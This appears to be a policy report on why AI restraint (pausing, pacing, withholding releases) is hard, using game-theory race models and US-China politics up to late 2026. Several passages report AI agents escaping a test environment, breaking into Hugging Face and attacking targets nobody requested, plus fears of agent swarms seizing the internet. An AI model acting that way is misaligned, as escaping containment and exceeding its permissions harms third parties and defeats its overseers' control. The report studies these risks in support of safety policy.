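# Geopolitical rivalry and private profit as obstacles to restraint in AI, and what employers can still choose

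## What does restraint in AI mean, and who wants it?

Restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means choosing to develop, release or use AI more slowly than the technology and money would allow. The idea is popular. In a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect the country's workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

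People who answer that AI is developing "too fast" may want different things slowed. One may fear human extinction and another the loss of a job in accounts, and different people would have to act to address each fear.

### Three kinds of restraint

The most ambitious kind of restraint applies to development. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can choose to train their next models later or more slowly than they could. A pause halts the development of more capable models, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for pacing, the milder option, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his plan, labs would keep training models but take long enough to align each one (to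 get it to behave as its makers intend), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from September 2026, Martin attributes the preference for pacing to fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the best hope is to slow development enough to get safeguards right first.

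OpenAI combined pausing with pacing in August 2026, after its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller runs continued, so the pause covered only part of the work, while development as a whole slowed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

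A lab can also finish a model and keep it from the public. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that look after critical software got access so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the same underlying model with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker one. Holding back a release doesn't have to slow development, since the lab can keep training the successor in the meantime. Sometimes a lab delays both. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of the development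 and release of its Astra model.

A handful of labs, and the states that can compel them, decide whether to develop and release AI systems. China already requires approval for products such as chatbots. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, sees this as proof that governments can slow releases when they want to. No government can do the same to labs in another country, so a worldwide slowdown would take an agreement between states.

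A much larger group can exercise restraint about jobs. An adopting company, one that uses AI in its own work, can choose augmentation (using AI to help its people) over displacement (having AI take over their jobs or tasks). Voters seem to prefer augmentation. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely US voters, who rejected an AI race focused on replacing humans, though the institute campaigns for that view and framed the questions as pairs of opposing statements. An employer could buy every new model and still keep all its staff, so this kind of restraint does not require anyone to stop training models. A halt in training would not protect the staff either, because the models already on sale can do a good deal of office work.

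### Two bakeries and a Sunday

Wanting restraint and practising it come apart for reasons that game theory describes. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Take two bakeries on one street, each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The town eats the same amount of bread either way. A bakery that opens on Sunday pays €200 in extra wages and takes €400 of profit from the other. With these invented figures, weekly profits are as follows, the first bakery's before the second's:

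| | Second bakery closes | Second bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First bakery closes** | €1,000 / €1,000 | €600 / €1,200 |
| **First bakery opens** | €1,200 / €600 | €800 / €800 |

If the second bakery closes, the first earns more by opening (€1,200 against €1,000). If the second opens, the first still earns more by opening (€800 against €600). Opening is therefore a *dominant strategy*, the better choice whatever the other bakery does. The same is true for the second bakery, so both open. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Yet both would earn more if both stayed closed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating.

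The €400 that each baker takes from the other is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone else, so the decision-maker doesn't count it. The broader term *collective action problem* covers any situation in which a group would gain by acting together but each member has reason not to act alone.

Suppose instead that opening alone brings in only €900, because regular customers resent a baker who opens while the other is closed. If the other figures stay the same, each baker does best by doing what they expect the other to do. This is a *coordination game*, in which cooperating is each party's best move provided it expects the other to cooperate. It has two Nash equilibria, both bakers closed and both open, and which one they reach depends on their expectations.

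In the coordination game, it may be enough for the bakers to promise to close and then check that the neighbour has closed. Checking doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a baker who sees that the neighbour is closed can earn €1,200 by opening. Those bakers need something that changes the profits, such as a bylaw with a fine of more than €200 for opening.

People who write about AI often describe the choice labs face as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. Martin uses the same term for labs that will not slow without assurance that rivals won't take advantage. Strictly, though, a lab that would slow down once it had that assurance is in a coordination game, because in a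 prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead even with the assurance. The loose usage obscures whether labs need only a reliable way to monitor each other or also a penalty for cheating.

### The case for slowing down

The most serious argument for restraint is that people may lose control of the AI systems they build. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, though this is his judgement and is not based on a measurement. In the same post, which appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he concedes that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

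Amodei bases his argument on recent events. AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, which has sharply sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. In the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

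Misuse by people is a more familiar danger. Martin, who used to work on national security at the US Treasury, points to an Anthropic report that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude models for research that could help build biological weapons. The flaws that Mythos Preview found would have been as useful to attackers as to defenders.

Another reason for restraint is to give society time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of pacing development so that society can "harden" against new capabilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who takes a whole day to say hello. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Workers also need years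 to retrain or change careers, and Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the risks.

The value of a pause depends on somebody using the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Amodei thinks today's models can, and that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

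### The case against

Delay has victims too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case with some arithmetic. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and compares humanity to a heart patient weighing risky surgery against a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose also that launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever

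(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That number is a break-even point, not a recommendation, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would put the limit at one in three. Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will tolerate far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

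When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, some waiting often becomes worthwhile. The best delay is longest when that research progresses slowly, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress. The best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would fit many of these results, so Bostrom's disagreement is with people who would wait for decades.

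Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw the labs' talk of imminent human-level AI as marketing spin, and counted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the sceptics. In a January 2026 interview summarised by NYU (2026), LeCun was still arguing that the industry's reliance on large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, risked leading it into a dead end. Mythos Preview, which came less than three months later, and the Hugging Face break-in that July both count against the view that such models are too weak to do harm. One can still believe that very capable systems will prove controllable, and the doubts about figures like Hubinger's are fair.

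The objection to restraint with the most political force is that it hands power to less careful people. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same point in September 2026, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Amodei accepts part of the objection, warning that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. The objection is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but it counts against a slowdown that also binds the rival only if the rival can cheat.

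### The public calls and what followed

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calls for a public and verifiable pause that includes "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. About 31,810 people signed, including Elon Musk. Six months later the institute acknowledged that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had intensified. Axios nevertheless credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable,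 in a year when the White House drew voluntary safety commitments from technology companies and Britain called a summit on frontier AI.

The institute's next attempt, on 22 October 2025, set conditions instead of a date. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories listed in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. One of the institute's pages gives 71,390 signatures and another gives 134,015. No prohibition followed. Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was unveiling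 capabilities so striking that its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or beats people across most kinds of work.

More than 1,200 employees of AI labs signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Several of the labs' chief executives asked for a slowdown that September.

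People with very different reasons want AI to go more slowly, including some who run the companies that build it, yet the work continues. *Companies Don’t Have to Slash Jobs Because of AI*, a 2026 essay in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East by a writer on corporate sustainability, gives a common explanation. The writer suspects that people will look back on early 2026 and wish they had stopped, but thinks that a general halt will not happen, because states are competing and there are "stunning amounts of money to be made". The prediction could be right even if the explanation is wrong, since a lab whose leaders thought the dangers overblown would carry on even without a rival. This report examines the stronger claim that rivalry between states and the money at stake prevent even people who want restraint from adopting it widely.

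## When does rivalry make slowing down a losing move?

Rivalry can explain why people who want restraint don't practise it, but only if slowing down would leave them worse off. Several researchers have built small mathematical models to find out when it would. One of the simplest comes from RAND, an American public policy research organisation, and much of the disagreement in this field is about whether one of the model's assumptions is right.

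### Two countries and one prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop it at a baseline pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety work. Exactly one country gets there first. What they should do depends on four numbers:

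- *A* is the payoff to the country that comes first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards.
- *x* is the chance that a country holding back comes first while its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

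The link between speed and danger is an assumption, though a plausible one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports it by arguing that a race would leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

If both countries hold back, each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by doing so and pays *c*, so accelerating is worth it whenever

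(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If a country's rival is already accelerating, the country will bear *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its decision. Accelerating too restores its even chance of coming first, which is again worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In this model, a country therefore always does better by racing when its rival races.

When the inequality holds, accelerating is a dominant strategy and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the gain, they are in a coordination game, where it is a Nash equilibrium for both countries to hold back and also for both to accelerate.

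Take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 before the shared cost, and its rival expects 44. Two different values of *c* then give these payoffs:

| | Both hold back | Both accelerate | One accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 10** | 60 each | 50 each | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower |
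| ***c* = 30** | 60 each | 30 each | 46 for the faster country, 14 for the slower |

At *c* = 10, a country that expects its rival to hold back can get 66 instead of 60 by accelerating, so both accelerate and end up with 50. At *c* = 30, accelerating alone would cut its payoff from 60 to 46, so mutual restraint is stable once both countries expect it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do the same, because it gets 30 by accelerating and only 14 by holding back.

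Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. If the country holds back, it gives up the 16 whatever its rival does, and it avoids *c* only if the rival holds back too. It should therefore hold back when *q* × *c* is greater than 16. At *c* = 30, it needs to be more than 53% sure that its rival will hold back, and at *c* = 160, more than 10% sure. At *c* = 10, it should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

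Like fear of disaster, a larger payoff for the country that comes second can turn one game into the other. If *c* stays at 10 but that payoff rises from 20 to more than 50, the gain from accelerating falls below 10 and mutual restraint becomes stable. A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI could therefore make restraint stable without the countries having to agree on an estimate of the risk.

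### Why coming second looks dangerous

The gap between *A* and *B* can arise without greed or ambition. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states can end up worse off than necessary even if all of them are content with the world as it is. No authority above them can make and enforce laws, so a policy that works well when others cooperate may be disastrous when they don't. In the resulting *security dilemma*, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. They respond in kind, and the first state then has more to fear. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this as Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security drive each other into competition.

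Jervis thought the trap was worse in some periods than others, depending on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage and whether states could tell each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. A government that watches a rival train a model like Mythos Preview can't tell whether the rival means to use it to repair software flaws or to exploit them.

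*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this kind of rivalry. Each side's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how much the rival's strength hurts. A country that gives up one unit of capability alone loses one unit of security. Because safety work slows a country down, the paper concludes that both sides will do as little of it as they can get away with. But the formula also implies that if both countries give up one unit, each loses only 1 − ψ, so the more a rival's strength hurts a country, the less that country loses from a joint slowdown. With ψ at 0.8, each side loses a fifth of what it would lose by slowing alone, and with ψ at 1 it loses nothing.

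### When the race has many rounds

Real countries can change course as they go. This helps them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated with no known end, because each can threaten to retaliate later if the other cheats now. If they know which round will be the last, the threat stops working. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat in it. Since both will cheat then anyway, neither can use the threat of retaliation to deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

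The threat of retaliation is weaker here than in an ordinary repeated game, because the arrival of AGI ends the race. Abraham and colleagues suppose that AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, a strategy game theorists call a *grim trigger*. For now, we ignore what the countries earn along the way. A country that accelerates first gets a one-round head start, which is worth 16 in the example, but only if AGI arrives during that round. After that both race, and the country that accelerated first bears *c* when AGI comes. With *c* = 10, accelerating first is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving within the round is above 10/16, or about 63%.

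Two countries that could not cooperate in the one-shot game can therefore cooperate in the repeated game, provided AGI is far enough off. A round is in effect the time it takes a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond, so slow detection undermines cooperation in the same way as an early arrival of AGI. Retaliation deters least when AGI seems close, which is also when the danger is greatest.

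Earnings before AGI arrives can matter more than either. If *p* is 0.9, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary business first. Suppose two racing countries each earn 2 more per round than two careful ones would, because more capable models sell better. That adds up to 18 each, more than the 10 they lose by racing. Both then prefer the race, so they no longer face a dilemma. If careful development earns more, for instance because customers pay for reliability, the same arithmetic favours restraint. Companies earn most of this money, so a government that wants to hold back has to consider what its own firms would lose.

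The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have the same structure. In any single round, two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each, while two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Racing is better for both in the short run, so players who look only at the current round would not see the dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each. Two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, which is less than 59 once the accumulated risk of ruin passes about 13%.

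### More racers, and what they know

More than two parties are building advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were far from the frontier, but the number of serious competitors affects the result.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race among any number of teams, *n*. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity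 between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Capability varies between 0 and μ. If no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself, a small cut in precautions raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

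*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for skill all make each team less careful. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

If enmity falls by half, the 60% in the top row drops to 20%. But extra teams do not always add danger. When skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins a race against many others.

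Surprisingly, teams in this model take more risks when they know how far along their rivals are, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. But the teams choose once and never respond to what the others do, so the result doesn't necessarily count against letting labs or governments monitor each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can change speed at any time, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A company that can hide its internal models until it releases them can build up a lead before its rival reacts. An agreement to slow down would therefore mainly need timely information about who has sped up, which can deter a race, although an inspector would probably also learn who is ahead, which can provoke one.

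### If one side's restraint makes everyone safer

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the full *c* when either accelerates, even if the careful country wins the race. This is why restraint is never the best reply to a racing rival in their model. The assumption makes sense if the danger comes from the race itself, such as a crisis that leads to war, but less sense if it comes from the winner's badly tested AI, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

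Suppose instead that the countries bear *c* only when a country that accelerated comes first. In the example, a country that holds back against a racing rival now has a 30% chance of preventing the disaster. Below about *c* = 23, both countries still race. Between about 23 and 53, they are in a coordination game. Above 53, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a country does not need to trust its rival. At *c* = 60, a country facing a racing rival expects 2 if it holds back and 0 if it races.

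Fudenberg and Koh get a similar pattern from a richer model. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when this risk is low. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a leader gains by slowing even if its rival never does. In between, it is stable for both to race and also for both to pace themselves. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows for a while, when its rival never will, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep both companies in a race that neither wants. Faster safety research and more patience about profits make pacing easier to sustain. The players are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think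 the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the pessimistic assumption to its limit by treating the rival's acceleration as a given. In the RAND example, that means setting *q*, the chance that the rival holds back, to zero. Tan compares the payoff from deploying AGI first with the payoff from watching a rival deploy it. The expected loss from a catastrophe appears in both and cancels out, so a bigger catastrophe deters neither side. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the reward for winning would remain. The algebra is right, but it leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way. How far the conclusion applies therefore depends on whether a rival's choice is still open, which has to be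 judged from evidence about particular governments and companies.

### Unequal countries that disagree about the danger

The RAND model also assumes that the two countries are equally capable, that they agree about the risk, and that AGI is certain to arrive. Abraham and colleagues list the last two assumptions among its limitations. On inequality between the countries, they note only that the benefits and costs might differ.

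Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption of equality. In their model, a state that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe, and one that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. They measure the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and luck plays a moderate part. Under their formulas, the states then race if the harm is below about 0.8 times the value of a safe win. Between about 0.8 and 2.2 times, they are in a coordination game, and above that each does best to pause whatever the other does.

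If one state has a lead large enough to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it does best to pause once the cost exceeds about 0.7, even if its rival races. The laggard goes on racing against a paused leader until the cost reaches about 1.6. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The laggard has little to lose by gambling, since it would probably lose a careful race. The experiment on falling behind supports this, at least in a stylised setting, because the players drawn to unsafe development were those who had fallen behind. An agreement may therefore have to offer more to the weaker side than to the stronger one.

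Roussel and colleagues argue that expert warnings, polls and safety summits since 2023 show the perceived cost rising, so a moratorium may soon be in each state's interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. But the perceptions that matter are those of the few people who set policy in Washington and Beijing, and public opinion polls are poor evidence of what those people think.

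Disagreement about the danger can be enough to start a race. If one country in the RAND example puts *c* at 30 and the other puts it at 10, the less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried country can foresee this, so its best reply is to accelerate too, even though it would have held back if its rival had been equally worried.

Pessimism about AI can also encourage racing. Tan shows that a country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to come first, equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between its estimates of each system's chance of being safe. If the harm is 100, and a government gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, the extra incentive is 20, which is more than the entire gain from accelerating in the RAND example. The incentive grows with the harm, so the people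 most afraid of AI may race the hardest if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

In the one-shot game, doubt about whether anybody will ever build AGI does not change whether accelerating is the better choice. If the chance were only even, the expected gain from accelerating and the expected loss would both halve, so the comparison between them would stay the same. Doubt matters more when the race has many rounds, because what the countries earn in the meantime carries more weight if AGI is distant or uncertain. Roussel and colleagues say that they allow for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formulas, so they are actually varying how much luck can upset a lead.

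### Could a handful of people settle it?

All these models treat a country or a company as a single player with fixed payoffs. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination difficult in practice. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among the people who seem to be giving in to the race, though all four say that AI poses a huge risk. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace asks whether, if the four agreed that they wanted to pause, they would really be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out how to police the deal. Grace admits that one of those people is the leader of China, but asks whether the problem is that nobody can contact him, that he can't be reasoned with, or that they have nothing he wants.

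Public statements by some of these men support Grace. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. By September, Altman and Musk had also said they supported pacing. If they mean it, they are in a coordination game, and talking to each other might be enough to change the outcome.

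One good reply is that these men's power depends partly on investors and boards, who back them on the understanding that their companies will keep advancing, and who might replace or abandon a chief executive who stopped. Musk has more control over his company than most, but he too needs capital from people who expect growth. The chief executive may therefore be in a coordination game while the company, which trains the models, is in a prisoner's dilemma.

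Each of them may also think his own lab is the safest, which gives him the extra reason to come first that Tan describes. Someone who believes this will accept a pause in principle but find every proposed pause inadequate, because any flaw might let a more reckless rival take the lead.

Trust also matters. Amodei went on to tell the Davos audience that an enforceable agreement would be hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and models two companies that can each stop for good, where neither is sure that the other is rational enough ever to stop. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. With a great deal of trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that will soon learn whether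 its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

The replies about borrowed power and self-belief are the more damaging ones, because they cast doubt on whether the four men would pause even if the others did. They could work on distrust together, and inspection might ease it. None of the replies shows that proposing a joint pause would hurt them. Slowing down alone can leave a player worse off, but a proposal doesn't require anyone to slow down first. Grace's point about China is harder to judge by reasoning alone, because it depends on how much the governments in Beijing and Washington fear AI itself and how much they fear each other.

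## Will the United States or China slow down?

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow AI development, though they had agreed to talk about AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Rivalry could explain why they went no further, or one or both governments may think the dangers are too small to justify slowing down, whatever the other does.

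### What Washington says

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who also fears losing America's edge over China, said that AI companies can regulate themselves, Qi reports.

Bessent's argument doesn't show what he would do if China were willing to slow down. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says an optimist can hope that Chinese cooperation would lead the United States to reconsider, while a pessimist will expect it to carry on regardless. In game-theory terms, the optimist thinks Washington is in a coordination game.

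President Trump's words fit the pessimistic reading better. On 24 September, with several AI chief executives already asking for a slowdown, he posted that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic in his talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping. He wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The post didn't mention the chief executives, but it left little room for the slowdown they wanted. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said he opposed strong regulations that would "control and suppress SI" and that he would not allow them.

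That is an objection to regulation itself, and no assurance about China would answer it. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A president who thinks the shared risk of a race is that low will want to accelerate even if he trusts his rival completely. Bessent's remark describes a country trapped by its rival, but Trump doesn't sound as if he sees it that way.

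### The June withdrawal

The American government has nevertheless interrupted the deployment of a leading model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and the more capable Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use altogether in response, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

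The Center for American Progress says the models were off the market "for weeks". By 14 July, when MacCarthy and Schonander published their account, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The public withdrawal therefore lasted at most 32 days. About twenty days would fit those dates, but neither account confirms it.

So Washington can stop a release within days, at least when the company is American. But the order restricted who could use finished models, not the training of new ones, so it was not an attempt to slow development. A government in a race would likely keep a powerful model away from foreigners anyway.

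The rest of Washington's policy is harder to explain if the government cares only about winning a race. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. The framework is nominally voluntary and its terms are secret, and the Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing system. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. American models therefore face tighter restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do, partly because American technology companies objected when the White House considered acting against the Chinese models. Washington seems willing to give up some commercial advantage when a particular model alarms it, but not to accept a general slowdown.

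### What Beijing says

The U.S. and Chinese governments each see the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Chinese state media portray the American debate over slowing down as a quarrel about how best to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst interviewed by Qi for Global Times, thinks American firms want everyone else to slow down because their own lead is shrinking, and that none of them will really slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

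Neither man is a specialist in AI safety, and Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants readers to believe than of what the American labs intend. But the suspicion has some basis. Amodei's proposal for pacing came with a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Even a slowdown proposed in good faith would preserve the American lead if everyone slowed equally.

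Xi has spoken more favourably of restraint than Trump has. When he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China founded, he said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He repeated the appeal at the White House in September, on the day Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, and in Shenzhen in November.

However, a government can demand human control of AI and still build as fast as it likes if it believes its own systems are controllable. "Human control" may also mean different things in Washington and Beijing. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that Chinese writers use many definitions of "loss of control", and for a one-party state the term may well include a chatbot that spreads forbidden political ideas.

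Around the start of September, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms for the coming AI talks. The broadcaster asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also asked Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies too, by first investigating them and subjecting them to third-party audits, and it named Anthropic as an example. The post mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm, which is the closest thing to an offer of mutual restraint in the public record.

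The Center for American Progress thinks that the United States already meets most of the demand about its own companies, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. This assessment is generous, because the federal framework is still secret and the Chinese government cannot know what it requires.

### Is China racing for the same prize?

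A government may want to build the most capable AI system before its rival does, or to use AI throughout its economy. If it mainly wants cheap, reliable AI in its factories and offices, it gains less from being a few months ahead.

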